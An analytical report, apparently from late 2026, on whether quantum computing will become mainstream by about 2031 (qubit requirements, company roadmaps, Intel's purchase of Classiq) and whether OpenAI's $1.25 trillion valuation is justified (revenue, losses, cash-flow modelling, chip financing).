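| 1 in 10 billion | 5,201 | 1,457 |

At Willow's error rates, this calculation would need about 5.2 million physical qubits. Halving the physical error rates would double the error-suppression factor of 2.14 and lower the starting logical error rate, reducing the total to about 1.5 million. Tan's figure of more than a million is therefore reasonable for a surface-code machine of this size. A real machine would need more qubits than these estimates, because it must also move data and prepare the special states that some operations consume.

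Better error-correcting codes can reduce the overhead, as can better qubits. IBM researchers published a code in 2024 that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, or 24 per logical qubit. They calculated that it could preserve the data for nearly a million cycles if physical errors were at 0.1 per cent, and that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 qubits to do as well. But each qubit has to connect to six others, some of them far away on the chip, whereas the surface code needs only connections between neighbours. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers can move their qubits next to each other, so they suit such codes better, but their operations are much slower.

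A machine with a compact error-correcting code and very low qubit error rates could therefore do useful work with far fewer than a million physical qubits. Most of the plans that fit Tan's dates depend on this.

### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Quantinuum has some of the strongest results with logical qubits. When it launched its 98-qubit Helios computer in November 2025, it reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits, using only about two physical qubits for each. Stevens (2026) writes in *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* that the company's progress in error correction has made it possible to pair its quantum processors with CPUs and GPUs.

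Such a low ratio is possible because the codes are small, which limits their protection against errors, so a count of logical qubits is of little use without their error rate. In Quantinuum's tests of real-time decoding on Helios, the logical error rate was still 0.719 per cent per layer of operations. At that rate, a calculation has about an even chance of an error after 96 layers, while useful calculations need millions or billions of operations.

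IBM is working on longer circuits. *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* (Dotson, 2026) described the chip in November. A year earlier, IBM had said it would reach 10,000 operations in 2027, so this part of its plan appears to be on schedule. These are operations on physical qubits, and users have to reduce the effect of errors by repeating the calculation and processing the results. That works for fairly short circuits, but the number of repetitions needed grows very quickly as circuits get longer.

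Other developers lead on other measures. IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, reported in October 2025 that its two-qubit operations succeeded more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The same year, physicists at the California Institute of Technology trapped 6,100 neutral atoms as qubits in one array but did not run a program that linked them. Google reported in October 2025 that Willow had simulated a physical system about 13,000 times faster than the company estimated a leading supercomputer could. The calculation used no error correction and had no immediate commercial use. The title of Vellante (2026), *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, describes the industry's next problem.

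None of these results combines many logical qubits with the low error rates that long calculations need. Quantum computing can't become "mainstream" in the stricter sense until a developer achieves both in one machine.

### Company roadmaps

The target date in most published plans is 2029 or 2030. The dates for Microsoft and Amazon come from 商傳媒, and the rest are from company announcements made in 2025 or earlier.

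| Company | Plan or forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations | 2029 |
| Quantinuum | Apollo, with hundreds of logical qubits | 2029 |
| Microsoft | A commercial quantum computer | 2029 |
| IonQ | 2 million physical qubits, encoding 40,000 to 80,000 logical ones | 2030 |
| Amazon | Peter DeSantis, a senior executive, expects the first small computers with commercial value | About 2031 to 2033 |
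| IBM | Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations | 2033 |

If every company kept to its plan, Tan's period would begin just as the first of these machines started up. Businesses would then have at most two years to test programs on them, compare the results with those from ordinary computers and decide to keep paying. Amazon's forecast is the least favourable to Tan, because its earliest date is about the end of his range and applies only to small machines.

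IBM's plan is the most detailed. Starling, due in 2029, has to perform 10,000 times as many operations as the coming Nighthawk chip, which is possible only with error correction. At 24 physical qubits per logical qubit, storing 200 logical qubits takes about 4,900 physical ones, and computing with them takes more. IBM scheduled two processors before Starling. Kookaburra, scheduled for 2026, is to combine error-corrected memory with a unit that computes on it, and Cockatoo, scheduled for 2027, is to link two such modules. A long delay to either would make the 2029 date hard to meet.

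IBM also has a fairly good record of meeting its target dates, but a company can meet a published target and still not have a machine that customers want. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 qubits by 2023, and in December 2023 it presented one with 1,121. It then built its main systems around smaller chips with lower error rates, because the extra qubits were too noisy to be of much use.

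IonQ's plan is much bolder, since the company was working with about 100 qubits when it announced the plan in 2025. Reaching 2 million in five years means doubling the number of qubits about every four months. Classical chips took about two years per doubling during their best decades. IonQ expects to reach 2 million by putting many ions on one chip and linking chips together, neither of which it had done at that scale when it published the plan.

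### How large a useful quantum computer must be

A standard problem for judging quantum computing roadmaps is calculating the energy of FeMoco, the enzyme part mentioned earlier. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that this would need about 2,100 logical qubits and 5 billion of the most resource-intensive operations. With surface-code error correction and a physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, they estimated that the calculation would take about 4 million physical qubits just under four days.

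IBM's Starling would have about a tenth of the logical qubits needed for the full FeMoco calculation and could perform at most a fiftieth of the operations. Blue Jay, planned for 2033, would have nearly enough qubits but could still perform only a fifth of the operations. On these numbers, IBM's customers could not do that calculation within Tan's three-to-five-year period, though they might study smaller molecules or simplified models of materials.

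The estimates have been falling, however, which is one of the best arguments for an early date. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits to break 2048-bit RSA encryption in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million could do it in less than a week. He kept the same assumptions about the hardware, so the reduction came from better algorithms and better use of error correction, in exchange for a longer run. If the number of qubits needed for chemistry calculations falls at a similar rate, a machine that looks too small in 2026 may be large enough when it is finished.

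Being able to break encryption would not by itself bring quantum computers into wide use. It would matter greatly to governments and to anyone with secrets to protect, but most businesses would respond by replacing their encryption, which they can do on ordinary computers.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, is using its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to assess whether any approach can, by 2033, produce a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe a concept for such a machine. DARPA's reviewers examine the research plan and its risks in the second stage and test the hardware in the third. IBM and Quantinuum were among the companies that reached the second stage in November 2025.

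Reaching that stage means the reviewers found a company's concept plausible, but they have not endorsed its dates. DARPA's deadline is also about two years after the end of Tan's range, and the machine only has to be worth running by then. Ordinary businesses would normally adopt such machines some years later, as customers learn to use them and manufacturers build more. The programme offers some support for useful quantum computing in the early 2030s, and somewhat weaker support for mainstream use by 2031.

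### Optimists and doubters

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, changed his public estimate of when quantum computers would be useful during 2025. In January he told financial analysts that 15 years would be early for very useful quantum computers and 30 would be late, and that many people would believe 20. Shares in several quantum companies fell by more than a third in a day. In March he invited the heads of quantum companies to Nvidia's annual conference and said on stage that he had been wrong. In June he said in Paris that quantum computing had reached an inflection point and could help with some interesting problems in the coming years.

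The two statements are closer than they seem, since "very useful" is a higher standard than helping with some interesting problems. No hardware advance between January and June was large enough to shorten the estimate from 20 years to a few. Nvidia's business interest became clearer over the same period, because it was developing NVQLink, a product it announced that October to connect its GPUs to quantum processors. Huang's change of mind is therefore poor evidence for Tan's date, although it shows that the largest maker of AI chips wants to be ready if quantum computing arrives early.

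Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum work, said in February 2025 that he expected to see commercial applications that only quantum computers can run within five years, or by early 2030. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who often criticises exaggerated claims about the field, has also become more optimistic. In November 2025 he called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's factoring algorithm before the US presidential election of 2028. Aaronson has less to gain from optimism than the companies do. However, he set no minimum size for the number to be factored, so factoring a tiny number would meet his description.

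In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, 32 specialists estimated how likely it was that, within ten years, a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in under a day. Their answers averaged between about a fifth and a third. The survey came before much of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and quantum computers might become commercially valuable before they can break codes. Even so, most of these specialists evidently thought that very large machines were more than a decade away.

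Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, has argued for two decades that noise will prevent quantum computers from ever outperforming ordinary ones in a useful way. The Willow result counts against his view, because the logical errors fell as the code grew, much as the theory of error correction predicts. A more common doubt is that the machines will work but have few customers. Hoefler and colleagues come close to this position, since they found most quadratic speed-ups too small to matter. This doubt would apply even if every company in the table met its target.

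The analyst Ian Cutress has also urged companies to be careful with Intel's quantum plans. In an article on longform.social, he is more cautious than Tan, advising scepticism about emerging technology because existing computers are hard to displace. Like Tan, he still expects data centres to combine CPUs, GPUs and quantum chips, and he says IBM, Google and Microsoft have realised this too.

### Intel's silicon spin qubits

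Intel has worked on quantum computing since 2015. Its qubits are single electrons trapped in silicon, in structures much like transistors. An electron's spin makes it behave like a tiny magnet, and the two directions this magnet can point in a magnetic field stand for 0 and 1. Each qubit is about 50 nanometres across, roughly a million times smaller in area than some other types. If useful machines need a million qubits, it helps to be able to fit them on a single chip and make them in an existing factory.

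Intel released Tunnel Falls, a chip with 12 of these qubits, to research laboratories in June 2023. It made the chip on the 300-millimetre wafers it uses for ordinary processors, and said that 95 per cent of the devices on a wafer worked. In 2024 its researchers published tests across whole wafers in *Nature* and reported that single-qubit operations succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. Intel has also made control chips that work inside the refrigerator, such as Horse Ridge II in December 2020, so that each qubit does not need its own cable to electronics outside. In January 2026 Quantum Zeitgeist, a trade news site, reported on work by Intel and Argonne National Laboratory to scale up silicon quantum computing.

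These are good results in manufacturing, but they leave Intel well behind in computing. Error correction depends heavily on operations between two qubits, which are usually harder than operations on one, and a 12-qubit chip is too small for the codes that Google and Quantinuum have run. To go from 12 qubits to a million by October 2031, Intel would have to double the number about every four months, nearly the same rate as in IonQ's plan. It could skip many of those doublings, since its factories already put billions of transistors on a chip. The difficulty is controlling a million qubits separately while keeping them cold and making them nearly identical.

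Cooling may be easier for Intel than for its competitors. Intel uses silicon spin qubits, which can work at around one degree above absolute zero, whereas superconducting qubits need temperatures about a hundred times lower. Refrigerators can remove much more heat at one degree, so control electronics can be placed beside the qubits. Given this design, it makes sense that Tan emphasized cooling in September.

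Evertiq's *Intel to acquire quantum software company Classiq* (2026), a summary of Intel's announcement, reports that Intel considers itself the only company able to make qubit chips and complex low-temperature control electronics at scale with conventional silicon equipment. Others are close behind, at least in making qubits. In 2025 the Australian company Diraq and the Belgian research centre imec reported two-qubit operations with more than 99 per cent accuracy on silicon chips from imec's industrial production line. Diraq also reached the second stage of DARPA's programme, as did two other developers of silicon qubits, Quantum Motion and Silicon Quantum Computing. 商傳媒 reports that IBM plans a separate factory, Anderon, to make only quantum chips.

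These companies' progress suggests that silicon qubits are a serious approach. It also means that the approach could succeed even if Intel doesn't lead the market.

### What Intel is buying with Classiq

Intel announced on 26 October 2026, two weeks after the Singapore panel, that it had agreed to buy Classiq. Liang reports that Tan described quantum computing as a "third pillar" beside CPUs and GPUs. He had expressed much the same idea in Denver in September. According to Evertiq, Intel plans to add quantum processing units to its CPUs, GPUs and custom chips. In Intel's terminology, these would be another kind of XPU.

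Classiq's software turns a description of a calculation into a quantum circuit. Without it, a programmer has to choose the individual operations and the qubits they act on, which becomes impractical for large programs. For example, a program can add two numbers using a circuit that works out the carries digit by digit, which takes few extra qubits but many steps in a row, or one that works out many carries at once, which is faster but uses more qubits. The programmer states the task and the machine's limits, and the software looks for a circuit that fits them.

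Intel compares Classiq's software with the design software that chip engineers use to avoid drawing each transistor by hand. The comparison would come naturally to Tan, who used to run one of the main suppliers of such software. Classiq's product mostly designs quantum circuits, though *Intel buys quantum software pioneer Classiq for $2.2B* (Wheatley, 2026) and Globes call it an operating system.

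Classiq's software also works with many kinds of quantum computer. insideHPC's *C12 and Classiq Partner on Spin Qubit Quantum Computing* (2026) lists superconducting, trapped-ion, neutral-atom and spin qubits, as well as simulators from Nvidia and Intel. Intel has promised to keep supporting other companies' hardware after the purchase. Classiq could therefore earn money for Intel even if a kind of qubit other than Intel's becomes dominant, as long as competitors are willing to depend on software that Intel owns.

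Intel did not disclose the price it will pay for Classiq. EconoTimes' *Intel Agrees to Acquire Classiq to Expand Its Quantum Computing Business* (2026) notes that Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, put the value at about $2.3 billion. Globes reached its figure of $2.2 billion by subtracting the roughly $100 million in cash that Classiq is thought to hold. Intel expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Shilov's *Intel bets on Classiq acquisition* (2026) gave the same timetable in mid-November.

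Tan said that the purchase turns Intel's quantum group into a "full-stack" business, covering everything from the qubits to the applications. Intel had already used that term for the quantum research it presented at an IEEE conference, which included work on hardware, software and algorithms. The purchase adds a product with paying customers, including Citibank and Rolls-Royce, and more than 600 academic users. It does not give Intel more or better qubits, and better software cannot speed up a problem for which nobody has found a good quantum algorithm.

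Globes reports that people close to Classiq know of criticism of the decision to sell to Intel. Intel bought several other Israeli companies, including the AI chip developer Habana Labs for $2 billion and the software company Granulate for $650 million. Globes considers most of these purchases failures, and Intel eventually closed Granulate. Quantum investors were apparently unimpressed too, according to the headline of *למה משקיעי הקוונטום לא התרשמו?* (גלעד, 2026). The price of more than $2 billion shows that Intel is serious about the technology, but so were its commitments to earlier acquisitions that did not work out.

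### Lip-Bu Tan's quantum investments

Tan has put his own money into quantum computing. 新浪网 calls his investment in the field substantial, but does not give amounts or name the venture holdings he disclosed in late September. Wheatley reports that Tan took part in two of Classiq's funding rounds, which raised $33 million in February 2022 and $110 million in May 2025 from all investors. Classiq announced the second round about two months after he took over at Intel.

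Globes describes Tan as the driving force behind Intel's purchase of Classiq. Intel's price is about eleven times the roughly $200 million Classiq has raised since 2020, so Classiq's early investors should do very well. If Tan still has his shares in Classiq, he will profit from a deal he promoted as Intel's chief executive. That is a conflict of interest for Intel's board and shareholders to examine, even if the purchase turns out to be excellent.

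He also has connections to other kinds of quantum computer. Quantum Zeitgeist reported in May 2026 that he had joined the board of PsiQuantum, an American company that aims to build a light-based machine with about a million qubits. AMD, Intel's main competitor in CPUs, also intends to invest in PsiQuantum, according to *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum* (Popa, 2026). Intel's investment arm has backed QuantWare, which makes superconducting chips. longform.social gives the sum as $178 million, but adds that the arm's investments don't always mean Intel will adopt the technology.

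Tan gains if investors and customers expect quantum computing soon, since that raises the value of his holdings and makes Intel's purchase easier to defend. He first invested in Classiq more than four years before the Singapore panel, which suggests that he believes in the technology and did not invent the forecast to promote the deal. He also knows more than most people about what several developers are planning.

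His investments are still weak evidence about whether the date is right. A venture investor expects many companies to fail and hopes a few will earn enough to cover the losses, so investing in quantum computing can make sense even if wide use by 2031 is unlikely. An investor can also profit long before the technology is useful. Classiq's shareholders will receive their money in 2027 if the deal closes on time, regardless of how many businesses are using quantum computers in 2031.

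## Whether OpenAI is overvalued and who will pay for the chips

In November 2026, investors bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. That valuation makes sense if revenue grows by roughly 30 per cent a year for a decade and OpenAI's heavy losses turn into large profits. Both could happen, but Hock Tan gave reasons to doubt them in Singapore on the same day that he and Lip-Bu Tan reportedly said OpenAI was not overvalued. Hock Tan's company, Broadcom, also earns more if OpenAI succeeds, so his opinion is weak evidence about the price.

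### Hock Tan's case for OpenAI and his doubts

The Standard attributes the view on OpenAI to both men, but only Hock Tan gives an argument for it in the panel coverage. Tan and Tan report that Hock Tan described the current boom as one for hardware suppliers, who sell the "picks and shovels". He expected future value to go to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, because they could take over business from software companies. He also thought the boom would not last unless those models created a lot of value. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to pay a high price for OpenAI.

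But he also said that OpenAI was still losing money because of its spending on training, and that its revenue proved only that frontier models had a lot of potential. In his view, most companies could not find a return on AI, and many investors had "no clue" what they were buying and were almost in a casino.

Most of this is compatible with OpenAI being worth its price. A company's value depends on its profits over decades, so a loss in 2026 doesn't prove that OpenAI is overvalued. The casino remark was about investors with extreme expectations, and people who understand a company poorly can still pay a fair price for it.

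The remark about companies finding no return is harder to reconcile, because those companies are OpenAI's customers. According to Deutscher, Hock Tan said that a sizeable part of AI developers' revenue from businesses comes from pilot projects. If a quarter of OpenAI's revenue came from pilots that customers later dropped, its valuation would be 33 times its remaining revenue. 李's *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本* adds that Hock Tan said demand for computing could slow sharply if advanced models are adopted more slowly than expected or stop improving. If OpenAI's revenue shows only potential, as he said, it can suggest that the company might be worth the price, but it hardly justifies confidence that it is.

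### Returns on corporate AI spending

Hock Tan compared businesses that experiment with AI to a child who spends $10 in an arcade in ten minutes and learns nothing. He thought most companies' uses of generative AI were still "subtle" and did not necessarily raise productivity.

Some earlier research supports his view. In July 2025, researchers at MIT's NANDA project reported that 95 per cent of the organisations they studied had seen no measurable return from generative AI. Their sample was small and the models have improved greatly since, so the figure is weak evidence about late 2026. A company can also benefit in ways its accounts don't show, for example when staff finish a task sooner and use the time for other work.

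Customers' spending is more recent evidence, and it is mixed. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses would be unlikely to keep doubling their spending on something useless, though a company can expand an experiment before it knows the result. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that over the next two months neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped.

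The Journal's sources blamed the slowdown on the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Some customers may simply have preferred Anthropic's or Google's models, in which case the slowdown is a problem for OpenAI and not a sign that AI isn't worth the money. Customers could also get good returns from AI while OpenAI gets little of the money, especially if cheaper Chinese models are good enough for them.

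### OpenAI's valuation and revenue

OpenAI's last completed funding round before the panel raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. By mid-September it was discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion (Hilotin, 2026, *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*). Two weeks later it was reportedly seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion (The American Bazaar, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly targets $1.4 trillion valuation in new $30 billion funding round*). Investors did not accept that price, and the first money, a reported $11 billion, arrived on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Six days later, the reported total was $15 billion (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

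| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Status | Multiple of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Paid | 17 |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | Under discussion | 24 |
| End of September | $1.4 trillion | Sought by OpenAI | 28 |
| November | $1.25 trillion | Paid | 25 |

It matters which valuation the two executives had in mind. On 12 October, the latest price anyone had paid valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and investors soon paid far more. If the executives meant the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, investors disagreed with them within a month.

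The last column uses September's annualised revenue throughout, which makes the March valuation look lower relative to revenue than it was. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion annualised, so investors in March paid about 37 times revenue. The multiple fell to 25 by November because revenue grew faster than the valuation.

Annualised revenue is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the figure combines current subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year. Such a projection can be too high if usage falls. Actual revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. That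 is a yearly rate of $40 billion, so the annualised figure of $50 billion is plausible for the end of a quarter in which sales were rising quickly.

At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, around 20 per cent below its internal target. That is enough to reach the $35 billion it expects for 2026, since a quarter at that rate adds $12.5 billion to the roughly $22.4 billion from the first three. The 2027 forecast of $105 billion is much harder to meet. If sales stay flat until the end of December, they would have to grow by about 11 per cent every month in 2027, bringing annualised revenue to about $175 billion by the end of that year.

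### Losses and computing commitments

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron (2026), citing audited documents in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the loss at about $38.5 billion. The figures differ because the larger one includes losses that did not come from running the business, while the smaller one is only the gap between revenue and the $34 billion in spending.

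龙 (2026) reports in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* that in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI spent $3.5 billion serving its customers, mostly on inference. That left a gross margin of 39 per cent, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. Research and development, including training, cost $8.6 billion, far more than OpenAI's total revenue. After other expenses, the operating loss was $9.3 billion. These figures support Hock Tan's explanation that training is the main cause of the losses.

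By the third quarter OpenAI's operating loss, including pay in shares, had grown to about $13.5 billion. Revenue grew faster, so the loss fell from 163 per cent of revenue in the first quarter to 135 per cent in the third.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). But its forecast for 2027 fell from $57 billion to $40 billion, so the two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI may therefore have brought some spending forward, though the lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue tripling.

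OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to cover its planned losses through 2027. After that it will need more money. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes an investor presentation that projects a cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, $193 billion of it falls in 2028 to 2030.

The same presentation puts the cost of computing through 2030 at $856 billion, compared with the $600 billion OpenAI gave investors in February. Only part of that is under contract. 박 reports commitments of about $750 billion to the end of the decade, up from the $665 billion OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, $750 billion is about $188 billion a year, well above the revenue forecast for 2027. OpenAI could presumably renegotiate some contracts if demand falls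 short, but its suppliers would then bear part of the loss.

### What growth would justify the price

A discounted cash flow estimates what a company is worth from the cash it will produce. Each future amount counts for less than the same amount today, because investors have to wait for it and may never receive it:

Value = cash held now + sum of [CF(t) / (1 + r)^t] + CF(10) × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

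CF(t) is the cash left over in year t, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is growth after year 10. The last term covers all the years after year 10.

If investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, OpenAI would need a cash flow of about $179 billion in 2036 (year 10) to be worth $1.25 trillion. Apple, one of the most profitable companies in the world, generated about $100 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. The calculation assumes that OpenAI starts with $130 billion in cash, burns $40 billion in 2027 and then burns about $64 billion a year through 2030. Its cash flow is then positive from 2031, rises in equal steps until 2036 and grows by 3 per cent a year after that.

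The revenue OpenAI needs depends on how much of it the company keeps as cash. The growth rates in the table start from $50 billion at the end of 2026.

| Share of 2036 revenue kept as cash | Investors require 10% a year | Investors require 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $900 billion; growth of 33% a year | $1,280 billion; 38% |
| 30% | $600 billion; 28% | $850 billion; 33% |
| 40% | $450 billion; 25% | $640 billion; 29% |

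These growth rates are far lower than OpenAI's recent ones, but very few companies have sustained similar rates for ten years from such a high starting point. Keeping 40 per cent of revenue as cash would also be hard. At the first quarter's gross margin of 39 per cent, OpenAI could not do it even if research cost nothing. It would have to make inference much cheaper relative to its prices, which Jalapeño is partly meant to do.

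OpenAI's price would look reasonable if the company met its own plan. Shilov (2026) reports in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* that the plan includes a tenfold rise in revenue. Starting from the $35 billion expected in 2026, revenue would reach $350 billion in 2030. It would then need to grow only about 9 per cent a year to reach $600 billion in 2036. If OpenAI reached only half its 2030 target, revenue would need to grow about 23 per cent a year after that. The disagreement about OpenAI's value is therefore largely about the next four years.

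The model also leaves out the risk of failure. If an investor thinks the shares have an even chance of becoming worthless, success must be worth $2.5 trillion today to justify the price. With a 30 per cent margin, revenue would then have to reach about $1.2 trillion by 2036. On these assumptions, the two executives could be right about OpenAI only if they are very confident in its growth.

### The comparison with Anthropic

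Anthropic, which sells similar products, became a public company in November 2026. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was worth about $1.4 trillion by 2 December. Two days later, Forlini reported that the shares were 45 per cent above their offer price, which would put the company's value near $2.2 trillion. Dina's figure is more likely, because an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic complained to the Financial Times that their valuations did not deserve to be within 20 per cent of each other. That complaint makes sense only if the valuations were close.

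| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | About $1.4 trillion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Gross margin | 39% in the first quarter | Above 80% in September reports |

The gross margins are not fully comparable, because Anthropic's excludes revenue it shares with the partners who sell its models. The difference in losses is clearer, as OpenAI lost about 24 times as much as Anthropic in the quarter. 박 reports that OpenAI's revenue was also lower. Anthropic's multiple would be below OpenAI's if Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $56 billion.

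This comparison makes OpenAI look expensive, but it also gives some support to Hock Tan's general argument. Deutscher reports, from Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier. A frontier model company can evidently grow very fast without losing tens of billions of dollars a year. It is less clear whether OpenAI can do the same, because it spends far more on computing and many people use ChatGPT for free. Advertising could bring in money from those users, and OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue has reached $3 billion.

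OpenAI also has less access to money than Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion in November. By early December OpenAI had not completed its $20 billion round and had given investors more time. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved. It plans to go public in 2027, and a listing would test the price better than a private round with few buyers.

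### Why capital could be the next shortage

Hock Tan thought capital might be a bigger constraint on AI than memory, chips or electricity, and Lip-Bu Tan named "capital and the cost of capital" as the main challenge ahead. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand. It matters a lot for data centres because the owner pays for the chips and buildings upfront and earns the money back over several years.

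Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, takes a year to start working and runs for five years before its chips are obsolete. Power and staff cost $1 billion a year. The owner has to earn enough to cover these running costs and repay its investors plus a return.

| Cost of capital | Revenue needed in each of the five years |
|---|---|
| 6% | $3.52 billion |
| 8% | $3.70 billion |
| 12% | $4.11 billion |
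| 16% | $4.54 billion |

If the return investors require rises from 8 to 12 per cent, the same data centre must earn 11 per cent more every year. Its owner can charge more per token, serve more customers with the same chips, or decide not to build. If the building is a year late while the investors' 12 per cent keeps accruing, the yearly revenue needed rises from $4.11 billion to $4.48 billion. Chips that become obsolete after four years would raise it to $4.69 billion.

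The effect on OpenAI's valuation is much larger because its profits are further in the future. In the discounted cash flow analysis, raising the required return from 10 to 12 per cent increases the cash OpenAI must produce in 2036 by more than 40 per cent. This is another reason the two executives' warning about capital is hard to reconcile with the opinion that OpenAI is not overvalued.

Signs that money was getting scarce appeared before they spoke. Osmonbekov reports that Firmus, an Australian data centre company backed by Nvidia, withdrew its share offering on 9 October after weak demand at the price it wanted. DBS's Tan Su Shan told the panel that markets were reassessing the risk of financing AI. But Anthropic's very large share sale five weeks later suggests that investors still have plenty of money for companies whose finances they like. A shortage is more likely to affect weaker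 borrowers, and OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

### How Broadcom and Intel raise money

Broadcom has been looking for investors to pay for OpenAI's chips. 龙 reports in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Broadcom wants more than $50 billion from Apollo, Blackstone and others for custom accelerators that would use several gigawatts of power. Broadcom expected a preliminary agreement by the end of 2026. A few days before the panel, Wallstreetcn had reported that Broadcom planned to raise $30 billion of debt for OpenAI, which may be part of the larger sum.

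In a typical deal of this kind, investors fund a separate company that buys the chips and rents them to the AI developer. The rent repays the investors, and the chips serve as security. The developer gets its hardware without paying the full price upfront, and the chipmaker gets paid on delivery. But used AI chips lose value quickly, and chips made for one customer are worth even less to anyone else, so lenders may want a guarantee from the chipmaker. Wallstreetcn reported such an arrangement in early October, in which $42 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, relied on Broadcom's credit. Another $18 billion of riskier debt was to wait for Anthropic's listing.

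Broadcom therefore has more at stake in OpenAI than an ordinary supplier would. OpenAI plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on Broadcom's chips, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Broadcom unveil chip to run models faster, cheaper* (2026), and that spending makes up a large part of Broadcom's sales forecast. If investors decided that OpenAI was overvalued, they would ask for a higher return on the chip financing or refuse to provide it, and Broadcom would sell fewer chips. If Broadcom guarantees any of OpenAI's debt, it could also lose money on chips it has already sold.

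With the agreement due within three months, Hock Tan had good reason to defend OpenAI's valuation. His criticisms deserve more weight because he spoke against that interest when he told a hall full of bankers and investors that OpenAI, his company's customer, loses money and that most companies get no return from AI.

Intel's connection with OpenAI is much weaker, so Lip-Bu Tan's opinion may be more independent, but he still benefits from enthusiasm about AI. In August 2026 Intel sold 210.5 million new shares at $95 each, raising about $20 billion instead of the $15 billion it had first planned. Intel doesn't have to repay this money, but each existing shareholder now owns a smaller part of the company. Intel must pay for its chip factories years before they earn anything, and data centres have the same problem.

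### The argument that AI is a bubble

At the Forbes Global CEO Conference, less than a week before the panel, Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, warned of a "classic bubble". CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026) also covers remarks there by Tan Su Shan and the head of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company.

In 2021, Dalio published a list of six signs of a bubble: high prices by traditional measures, prices that assume unsustainable growth, many new buyers, widespread optimism, purchases with borrowed money, and unusually large purchases far in advance. OpenAI fits at least three of these. Investors value it at 25 times its revenue, others are borrowing to buy chips for it, and it has committed to about $750 billion of computing before it has the customers to pay for it. The advance commitments are the most dangerous of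 the three because OpenAI must pay even if demand falls short.

One reply is that demand is real. Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed during the internet bubble of the late 1990s, whereas in September 2026 Intel could fill only half its orders for CPUs. But customers can order more than they need during a shortage, and the shortage may not extend to every kind of chip. In early December The Information carried a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If those problems spread, they will weaken both this reply and the executives' forecast that scarcity will last another two to three years.

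Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, replied differently in November. He accepted that an investment bubble poses risks but thought the task now was to tell sound moves from excessively risky ones, according to Young (2026), in *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*. This is reasonable, although he has an obvious interest in OpenAI's moves being judged sound.

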